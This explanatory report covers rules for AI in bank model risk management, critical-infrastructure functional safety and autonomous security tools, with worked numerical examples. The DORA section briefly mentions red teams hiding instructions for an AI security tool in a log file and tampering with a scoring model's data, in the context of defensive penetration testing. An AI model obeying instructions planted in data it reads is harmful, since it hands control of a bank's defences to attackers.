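The steps below follow the current US text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, but banks elsewhere do much the same.

The bank first enters its credit-scoring model in an inventory of the models it is using or developing. A useful entry lists the model's owner, purpose, version and data sources, and any other models that depend on the score. If the bank's pricing model and its forecast of loan losses both use the score, an error in the score will distort both, and a validator who looked at each model separately could miss the connection.

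The bank then rates the model's materiality, which reflects how much business depends on the output and what the bank uses it for. A model that decides on $4 billion of loans a year and helps the bank control its credit risk rates high on both counts. The model that forecasts how much cash the ATMs need rates low, so the bank may only have to keep it on the list and watch for changes that would make it more material. The rating determines how much work follows, which gives a lending department in a hurry a reason to argue for a low one, so an examiner should ask who approved it.

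Developers have to document how they built the model, starting with a clear statement of its purpose. They test it on borrowers left out of the training data and on a later period, for example by training on loans from 2019 to 2022 and testing on loans from 2023. They also record their judgements, such as which borrowers to exclude. If they dropped every borrower who got a payment holiday during the pandemic, the model may look more accurate than it is, and nobody could tell from the test results alone.

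Validators who did not build the model then examine this evidence. They assess whether the design makes sense. A complex model may have no theory to check, so they may use interpretability measures or compare it with another model. Validation normally comes before first use. If the bank urgently needs the model earlier, it can limit the risk, for instance by capping the size of the loans the model may approve.

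Once borrowers have had time to repay or default, the bank compares predictions with outcomes. The table does this for 10,000 loans.

| Predicted risk of default | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 66 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 171 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 103 |
| Total | 10,000 | 280 | 340 |

The model underestimated defaults by 60, and 51 of those were in the middle group. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults in that group would differ from the prediction by more than about 21 only one time in twenty. Defaults are not fully independent, since one factory closure can ruin many borrowers in the same town, but a gap this large needs an explanation. Until the developers find one, the bank could use an overlay, a manual correction that raises the middle group's predicted risk from 4% to 5.7%.

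Between these comparisons, the bank watches for drift, for example when a new partnership with car dealers brings in a different kind of borrower.

These requirements depend on what the US agencies call "effective challenge". The people who criticise a model need the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. A head of validation whose boss earns a bonus on loan volume may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing. An examiner can test this by asking for the cases in which validators objected to a model. If they approved all forty models they reviewed in three years without asking for a change, probably nobody in the bank is able to reject a model, although it is possible that the developers are excellent.

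This is human oversight of a model by a few specialists over months. It doesn't show whether a loan officer who sees the model's score can spot a bad one.

### The US change of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, with a cover letter titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management*. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

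The table shows the main changes, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Broad enough to cover many simple quantitative tools | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Review | Each model at least once a year | No set interval |
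| Independence of validators | Specific suggestions, such as linking their pay to the quality of their reviews | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Board of directors | The board or its delegates approve the policies and review them every year | Clear roles and accountability |
| Models from vendors | Evidence from the vendor, and plans in case the vendor fails | An understanding of the model and monitoring of its results |
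| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or the OCC | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

Smaller banks may still need the guidance if they use many complex models or do business that is unusual for a community bank. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

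The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory guidance was never formally binding, but SR 11-7 referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations, and banks could not be sure what would happen if they ignored them. An examiner who finds that a bank has not validated its scoring model for four years can no longer criticise the bank solely for departing from the guidance.

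The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In August, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a uniform definition of that term for enforcement, in a rule meant to focus examiners on material financial risks, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026). This focus suits a supervisor concerned with bank failures, but it gives little protection to applicants. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If a model wrongly refuses 300 people who would each have borrowed $10,000 at a margin of 3%, the bank loses about $90,000 a year, which a large bank could reasonably call immaterial. The people refused would have to rely on consumer and anti-discrimination law.

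### What still governs generative and agentic AI

The new guidance covers ordinary statistical models and AI models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a scoring model built from decision trees but not a language model that reads applicants' payslips. But if the language model extracts the income figure that the scoring model uses, a validator of the scoring model still has to check the quality of that input, and so has to find out how often the language model misreads a payslip.

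The excluded systems are still regulated. Under the same footnote, banks should use their general risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls. They must still operate safely and soundly and follow the consumer laws that require accurate reasons for refusing credit. Separate guidance on suppliers covers systems that banks buy, and the agencies plan to replace it. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives 16 December as the new deadline for comments on the draft replacement, which is also not binding.

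In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. The framework is most relevant to generative and agentic systems. Examiners look at what a system may do, what would happen if it failed, which controls limit it, who is accountable, how the bank would recover, and what evidence shows that the controls work. A system's classification can depend more on the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much authority the bank has given the system than on its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

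According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reliability monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For human oversight, the OCC framework distinguishes approval before an action from active monitoring by someone with the practical ability to intervene. Explainability is one of several factors in rating a system's risk. Some principles of model risk management may carry over, with adjustments for systems whose answers vary or that a vendor keeps updating.

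Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework creates no requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks that know which questions their examiners may ask will probably prepare answers anyway.

In April the agencies also promised to formally ask the public, "in the near future", about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. This was still only a plan in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and no request appears to have come out by early December. Regulators have instead questioned banks privately. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that the questions included whether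 banks use AI agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Private questioning is quicker, but outsiders cannot comment and banks cannot learn from each other's answers.

The opinion article in American Banker accepts that the 2011 rules were badly suited to language models but objects that the agencies removed them without a replacement. That objection is weaker now that the OCC has published its framework, although the framework covers only the banks the OCC examines. The agencies also probably didn't need to remove so much. Annual validation makes little sense for a model that its vendor may change every month, but comparing outputs with outcomes and letting qualified people reject a system make sense for any technology. The resulting gap in the rules matters most for security agents that act without approval.

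### Britain, Singapore and the EU

The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. The Bank of England, Singapore's financial supervisor and the EU have all kept generative AI within the scope of their rules or proposals.

The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model covers qualitative outputs, so a language model that sorts applicants into "refer" and "approve" could fall within it. A bank must make a senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework, and the regulator can hold that person to account under Britain's rules for senior managers. Validators can therefore appeal to that manager if the lending department ignores them. The statement also treats weak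 explainability as part of a model's complexity. An opaque scoring model may therefore get a higher risk tier and more intensive validation, but the bank may still use it.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore opened a consultation on guidelines for AI risk. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risk, and would explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Reliance is a useful addition to the US criteria because the same scoring model would rate higher at a bank that lets it refuse applicants automatically than at one where an officer decides.

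| | Britain's SS1/23 | Singapore's 2025 proposal | AI Act on credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Independent validation and monitoring, according to the model's risk tier | Testing and monitoring throughout the life cycle, according to materiality | An appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, with metrics in the instructions |
| Human oversight | A responsible senior manager, and limits on how the bank uses a weak model | Oversight by the board and by people who supervise the AI in use | People able to understand, override and stop the system |
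| Explanation | Weak explainability adds to the complexity rating | Explainability suited to the use | Outputs the bank can interpret, and an explanation for the applicant |

The AI Act is the only one of the three that is binding legislation, and its starting point is harm to applicants. The provider has to address the risk to the 300 wrongly refused borrowers, however little their refusals cost the bank. But Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, so a model that scores only companies is not high-risk on this ground. It also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's scoring model could therefore be high-risk while the model that freezes a customer's account on suspicion of fraud is not, even though a frozen account can do more immediate damage than a refused loan.

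For banks, the Act relies partly on existing supervision. A bank that builds its own scoring model can meet much of the quality management requirement by following the internal governance rules of EU financial law. It must still set up the Act's risk management system, monitor the model after it is placed on the market, and report serious incidents. The national financial supervisor will normally check the model. This avoids sending two sets of inspectors to the same bank, but supervisors trained to protect banks' solvency will also have to protect applicants' rights, which means looking at wrongful refusals as well as defaults.

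In 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions. In June, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks nevertheless welcomed the delay of the high-risk rules.

### Rules that assume someone can explain the model

Most model risk rules do not separately require explainability, but they are hard to follow without it. Developers have to document why a model works, validators have to judge whether its design is sound, and boards have to understand its limits. All of them need some account of how the model reaches its results. *Managing Explanations* (2025) examines what happens when a bank uses a model too complex to explain in this way. The paper is by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, which helps financial supervisors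 around the world.

Existing explanation methods cannot fully meet explainability requirements, because the explanations may be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. A bank that followed the rules strictly might have to give up a model even if it performed much better than a simpler one, but under a loose reading the bank could claim to have explained the model by adding a chart of Shapley values to its documentation.

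The paper proposes that supervisors openly allow banks to trade some explainability for performance if they assess the risks and manage them with safeguards such as closer monitoring, better data governance and human oversight. This is more honest than treating weak explanations as good ones. But it relies heavily on human oversight, and review by loan officers can add more errors than it removes.

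Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are stricter about models that calculate how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses. They suggest that supervisors could restrict complex AI models to certain types of risk or apply an output floor, which limits how far a model error can lower the capital requirement, even if no one can find the error. Under the international Basel rules, for example, a bank's own models may not bring its total risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement is based, below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

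Loan applicants have no comparable protection. A floor works because the supervisor cares about a total, in which errors on individual loans can cancel out. An applicant who is wrongly refused doesn't benefit when someone else is wrongly approved. The case for trading away explainability is therefore weaker for credit decisions than for many of a bank's internal forecasts.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

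A good scoring model is of little use if its server fails or an attacker changes its data. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers AI systems as part of the software a bank depends on, whether the bank builds, buys or rents it, but has no special regime for AI.

DORA makes a bank's management responsible for technology risk. The bank must know which systems support its critical functions, protect them, detect anomalies, keep backups and rehearse recovery. It must also record, test and approve software changes through a controlled process. A bank whose AI vendor may replace the model unannounced can comply only if it gets notice of updates or detects them with its own tests. Anand and colleagues reported in October that the European Central Bank and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve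 their recovery plans because they feared that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than expected.

A bank must report major technology incidents to its supervisor. The first notification is due within four hours of the bank classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank became aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. An incident can be major even if no attacker was involved. If an AI security tool mistakes normal traffic for an attack and disconnects a payment server for three hours, leaving 15% of the service's customers unable to pay, the incident would probably count as major, because it disrupts a critical service for more than two hours and affects more than 10% of its users.

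A scoring model that slowly becomes less accurate would probably never trigger an incident report under DORA. An incident must compromise the security of the bank's systems, and a model can drift while running without interruption on a secure server. DORA therefore supplements model risk management but cannot replace it.

At least once a year, banks must test the systems that support critical or important functions. Supervisors also select larger or more important firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. Specialists first study which attackers might target the bank and how they work. A red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, while only a few of the bank's staff know about the test. Afterwards, the red team and the bank's defenders review the results together, and the bank must draw up a plan to fix the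 weaknesses.

An AI system can be a target in such a test or part of the defence. The red team might tamper with the data going into a scoring model, or hide instructions for an AI security tool in a log file that the tool will read. This is more realistic than a laboratory test, but one campaign every three years cannot show how often a tool misses attacks or blocks innocent customers, so the bank needs to measure those error rates separately. A vendor may also have updated the tool many times before the next campaign.

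DORA's rules on suppliers cover AI that the bank does not run itself. The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts and check a supplier before signing. For a service that supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit, require the supplier to take part in penetration tests where relevant, and provide for an orderly exit. A bank that rents a scoring service should be able to name a replacement and say how long the switch would take. A small lender may get little from its audit rights, since it is unlikely to send its own inspectors to a large cloud company.

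EU authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. If twenty banks buy scoring or security tools from different vendors that all use the same language model, one faulty update to that model could affect all twenty. Each bank's register must cover the subcontractors behind its critical services, so supervisors could find this shared dependency by comparing registers if the vendors disclose which model they use.

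## What critical-infrastructure rules require

The operator of a power grid or water plant often cannot suspend a faulty system and do its work by hand, as a bank can when an update breaks its loan-scoring model. The operator's computers are operational technology, meaning hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

Errors in these systems have physical effects. If an AI system puts too little chlorine in drinking water, people may fall ill before a laboratory finds the problem, and reversing the decision would not undo the harm. Many control loops, in which software takes a measurement and adjusts the equipment, also run too fast for a person to approve each action. A protective relay, for example, disconnects a faulty high-voltage line in roughly a tenth of a second.

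Shutting down a plant can also be dangerous. When a water plant's pumps stop, pressure in the pipes falls and dirty groundwater can leak in through cracks. When a large power station disconnects suddenly, other sources have to make up the loss within seconds or parts of the grid may lose power. The safe state is therefore often a simpler way of running the plant, and an assessor needs evidence that the simpler way works.

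### The two tests of a safety component

Point 2 of the AI Act's Annex III makes an AI system high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Article 3, a component counts as a safety component if either it performs a safety function or its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explains both tests with examples from regulated products.

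| Test | What counts | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property | Software that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown | Software that checks bills |
| Consequence of failure | A fault would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended | Software that makes a gas boiler more efficient, if a fault could cause a fire or carbon monoxide | Software that fits heating times to a household's habits, if a fault only means a cold room or a higher bill |

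An assessor applies the purpose test by reading what the provider has written about the system. The consequence test requires the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail, so a provider cannot avoid this test by marketing its boiler software as an energy saver.

### How the draft narrows them for infrastructure

The European Commission's chapter on infrastructure proposes a narrower reading. An AI system counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, finding worn parts, triggering a safe stop or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs, organises or optimises does not count, nor does software used solely for cybersecurity. Under this reading, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, as is a system that recognises heavy loads on weak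 bridges, but a system that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk if separate systems handle safety.

The operator must also be a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same pressure sensor would therefore be high-risk at a designated water company but not at a small one without the designation, although a burst main could injure people in either case. Designations can be confidential, but according to the draft, a water company can require compliance with the AI Act in its contracts without revealing its status, and providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for all customers.

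If a system is high-risk under point 2, the provider assesses it without a notified body, and the requirements start in December 2027. The assessment route and start date are the same as for credit scoring. The provider registers the system at national level, so the public will not find it in the EU database.

The narrow reading nearly removes the consequence test. One of the draft's examples is an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The draft states that a fault could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes the system because the link to harm is indirect. Indirect harm can still be serious, because a long blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment at home.

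Recital 55 of the Act gives the Commission's reading some support, because it describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity or people's health and safety. But Article 3's definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers people, and a recital cannot override an article, so a court could well read point 2 more broadly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

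Some of the examples also conflict. The draft treats software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. But it excludes such software when it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because this only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Yet an earlier chapter states that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. The best way to reconcile the examples is to ask whether the operator relies on the software for a critical function, but the draft does not clearly state this test.

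Maintenance software is similarly hard to classify. Finding worn parts is on the list of safety functions, but the draft excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. Classification thus depends on what else is in the plant, and the same tool might be high-risk at a plant with no independent shut-off valve but outside the rules at a plant that has one. An assessor cannot classify the tool from its documentation alone and should ask for the plant's safety design.

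The consultation ran until 23 June, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Operators should record the reasons for their classification now and recheck the classification when the final text comes out, especially if they rely on one of the conflicting examples.

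### NIS2, NERC CIP and IEC 62443

Security law applies to an operator's AI whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors including energy, transport and water to manage risks to their network and information systems. This includes handling incidents, keeping backups, checking suppliers and assessing whether their security measures work. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules. After a significant incident, the organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification.

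These duties are general enough to cover AI, though they do not mention it. Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises data or the availability of a service, with or without an attacker. If an AI controller wrongly shuts down half of a city's pumps, the water company will probably have to report it. But NIS2 does not specify how often the controller may be wrong or how an assessor should test it.

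The NERC CIP standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes and enforces for the high-voltage grid, are more specific. They are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada, and focus on computers whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that adjusts voltage would meet this test, while one that forecasts next week's demand probably would not. The test is based on the reliability of the supply, so unlike the Commission's draft, it doesn't require anyone to show a direct path to physical harm.

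Some CIP standards are written as if software behaves the same way until someone changes it. CIP-010 requires utilities to authorise changes to important systems and check that those changes have not weakened security. A retrained model should count as a change, but it is easy to miss if it arrives as a data file. Even if the utility notices, the required check concerns security controls, so a model that has become worse at controlling voltage could pass. CIP-004 requires training and background checks for people with access to these systems, but has no equivalent requirement for an AI agent with the same access.

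IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. The operator divides the plant into zones, controls the connections between them, and gives each zone a target security level. The levels range from 1, for protection against accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against skilled attackers with large resources. This approach works well for AI because a water company, for example, can put its AI system in a separate zone where it receives data from the control network but can't send commands back.

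Other parts of IEC 62443 suit learned models less well. It requires control systems to validate their inputs, which for ordinary software can mean rejecting a pressure reading of minus 5 bar. But an attacker could mislead a learned model with a series of readings that are each plausible on their own. IEC 62443 also requires that outputs go to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. An engineer can program that state for a valve, but the software has to recognise that operation is no longer normal, and it may not do so if a misled model keeps issuing commands that look ordinary.

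A plant can therefore comply with all of these security rules and still have a model that makes a dangerous mistake on an unusually cold day, with no attacker and no software change, because security tests are not meant to find such mistakes.

### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with Australia's cyber agency and seven partners in North America, Europe and New Zealand. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a plant needs AI for the job at all, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

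According to the guidance, predictive models trained on sensor data typically run close to the equipment, where they might detect a failing pump, while large language models more often run in business networks on data exported from the plant. Because language models can produce plausible but false information, the guidance concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in critical infrastructure.

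CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. If a model only makes recommendations, the plant can send them through its existing procedure for approving changes. If the model directly influences control, trouble can escalate before anyone notices, so the guidance recommends using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. For example, if an AI system adjusts the chlorine dose every minute, nobody can approve all 1,440 adjustments a day, but the plant can require approval for any dose outside the past year's range.

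Staff overseeing the AI also need the skill to take over from it. Those who rely on AI for years may forget how to run the plant manually. The guidance recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. An assessor can test whether staff can take over by switching the AI off during a planned exercise and timing how long they take to stabilise the plant.

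Too many false alarms will undermine this kind of oversight. Suppose 2 of a plant's 200 pumps develop a fault in a given month, and a model detects 90% of faults but also flags 5% of healthy pumps. The model will produce about ten false alarms for every two real ones, and a tired operator may start to dismiss them all. The guidance therefore calls for operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults.

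Plants should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and should set in advance the performance thresholds at which they will do so. They should test AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant. Contracts should let the operator switch off AI features built into a vendor's products.

The guidance is sound, but it is voluntary and mostly leaves the numbers to the operator. Its worked example shows the weakness of this approach. A fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early, and sets no minimum for the share of failures the model must catch, although a missed failure could be far more expensive and dangerous than an early replacement.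 An assessor should ask for that minimum before considering the savings.

### Target failure rates

Functional safety engineering is the discipline of making sure that protective systems, such as an emergency stop, work when needed. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, sets numerical reliability targets for four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate targets for functions that act only occasionally and those that act frequently or all the time.

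| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for occasional use | Dangerous failures, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

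Engineers derive the required safety integrity level (SIL) from the risk. Suppose pressure in a water main would become dangerous once every ten years without protection, and the company will accept one burst every 5,000 years. The protective function may then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 2. Neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides a comparable method for deriving a pass threshold from the harm.

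Engineers can calculate hardware failure rates from records of how often valves, sensors and relays break. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes, which every copy shares. IEC 61508 deals with these mistakes mainly by requiring developers to write a precise specification, build the software from it and check each step.

Learned components do not fit this process well. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) explains that their behaviour depends more on data than on a specification. A tester can completely check a rule such as "open the relief valve above 8 bar", but developers use machine learning for a task such as "recognise an abnormal vibration" because no one can write a complete rule for it.

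The report warns that training on additional observations can pull a model towards common conditions and away from the rare but real ones that a safety function exists to handle. A model that keeps learning in use also moves away from the behaviour that the engineers tested. The problem is smaller where the physics is well understood, because engineers can check the model against a known relationship, such as the one between flow and pressure.

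Testing alone can rarely provide enough evidence of reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 500 times, a tester needs about 1,500 realistic trials without a failure. That may be possible in an accurate simulator. For the same confidence in a function that acts continuously at SIL 2, the tester would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years on one machine.

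### A simple monitor around the AI

TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second is the easiest to assess because the safety case does not depend on the AI being right.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) described the report's main designs while the report was still a draft. A supervisor can restrict the AI to actions within safe limits. A conventional backup, which may do the job less well, can take over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. If engineers know neither safe limits nor a suitable backup, they can run several AI components and combine their outputs by voting.

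Suppose a water company uses AI to choose pump speeds that save electricity. A short conventional program on separate hardware, with its own pressure sensor, keeps the pressure between 3 and 8 bar. If the AI outputs a speed that would push the pressure outside this range, or stops responding, the program switches to a fixed pumping routine so that the water keeps flowing. Engineers can specify and test this program by the usual methods.

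The monitor enforces only the limits its engineers thought to include. If the AI switches the pumps rapidly between two speeds, it can send damaging pressure waves through the pipes even though the average pressure looks normal, so the monitor must also limit how quickly the speed changes. An assessor should ask how the engineers chose the limits and try commands that are harmless individually but dangerous in sequence.

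The AI also affects how reliable the monitor has to be. In the earlier example, pressure became dangerous once every ten years, and protection that failed once in 500 times was enough. If the AI issues a dangerous command once a year, the same protection will allow a burst about every 500 years, ten times as often as the company accepts. The monitor must then fail no more than once in 5,000 times, which is SIL 3. So the company still has to measure how often the AI issues dangerous commands, and should repeat the measurement after each update.

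A monitor is also of little use when nobody can state the limit simply. A camera system that stops a machine when a person comes too close has to recognise people, and a conventional program cannot easily check whether it has missed one. Voting among several models may help, unless they fail together. If none of them was trained on images of people in rain gear, they may all miss the same worker. Egawa and Mariani therefore recommend diversity in the development teams, training data, sensors and types of AI. An assessor should still count how often the models miss the same person.

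TR 5469 classifies AI technologies by how far they can comply with existing safety standards, and their uses by their effect on the system. It describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set some. According to DIN's project page, Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI, adds AI that verifies safety functions, and is meant to be applied together with the safety standards for each field. The comment period on a draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. Some safety standards explicitly forbid AI inside a safety function, so engineers who want to use it there before the series is finished should first check the standard for their field.

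## Autonomous security tools: which criteria exist and which are missing

A simple monitor can protect a water company's pumps because engineers can state the limits it must enforce, such as a pressure between 3 and 8 bar. Nobody can state comparable limits for attacks on the company's computers, because attackers change their plans and try to look like ordinary users. Some security teams therefore use autonomous security tools, which use AI to detect, investigate, test for or repair security problems and can act without a person approving each step.

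### Three kinds of tool

| Tool | What goes in | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert triage and response | Alerts and logs from computers, accounts and networks | Dismiss an alert or pass it on, lock an account, disconnect a computer |
| Authorised penetration testing | A list of permitted targets, with rules and a time limit | Look for weaknesses and prove that an attacker could use them |
| Finding and patching flaws | Source code and the tests that come with it | Report a flaw, write a fix and sometimes install it |

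A bank's security software might raise an alert when an employee logs in from an unusual country. A triage tool collects the related logs and judges whether the alert matters. If the bank has given it permission to respond, it can also lock the account. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, mentions teams that are experimenting with several AI agents that coordinate a defence and check one another.

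A penetration test is a crime without the system owner's permission, but an AI tool works the same way with or without that permission.

Google DeepMind's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025) reported that its agent, which finds and patches flaws in code, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Researchers reviewed every fix before submitting it, so the agent was not fully autonomous.

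The three kinds of tool fail in different ways. A mistaken response interrupts a service within seconds. A penetration test that goes outside its scope can damage another company's computers. A bad patch can break a program, or leave the flaw open while people believe it is fixed.

### The case for acting at machine speed

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Some attackers were misusing software designed for authorised testing. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, describes many incidents at US government bodies and infrastructure operators. Both agencies found that AI had made attacks faster and more numerous but had not introduced new techniques.

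On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents was a real prospect in the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, partly because AI finds them faster, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This is compatible with an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September if attackers mainly used AI against old weaknesses that organisations had never fixed.

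Defenders already had little time. The security company CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* found that criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. CrowdStrike sells automated defences, but if its figures are roughly right, a team that takes an hour to reach an alert will often be too late. According to Futurescot, the NCSC envisions "red" agents looking for weaknesses while "blue" agents detect and contain breaches at machine speed.

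This evidence supports responding fast, but not necessarily letting software choose the response. Most of CISA's advice concerns ordinary measures, such as installing updates promptly and dividing networks into separate parts. For containment, it recommends that designated people carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". A bank could decide in advance to disconnect any laptop that shows certain signs of attack, and have a simple program do it. The bank needs an AI's judgment only for situations it could not describe in advance.

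### A million events a day

Suppose a bank's systems record a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detection tool flags 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,900 | 998,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9% of the alerts are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 92 hours a day, or seven hours each for about 13 analysts. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, 20 of a million records are malicious. For two-thirds of its alerts to be real, even a detector that caught all 20 could flag at most one in 100,000 harmless records.

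Better detection would hardly reduce the workload, but if the false alarm rate of the bank's tool fell to 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alerts and the review would take 17 hours.

Suppose the bank also adds an AI triage tool that dismisses 95% of the false alerts and 2% of the real ones. The analysts then get about 147 alerts, or 12 hours of work. But the bank misses about three malicious events a day instead of one, and nobody looks at the dismissed alerts. Analysts would have to review a random sample of them to estimate how many were real. Checking 100 a day would take more than eight hours and turn up about six real ones a month.

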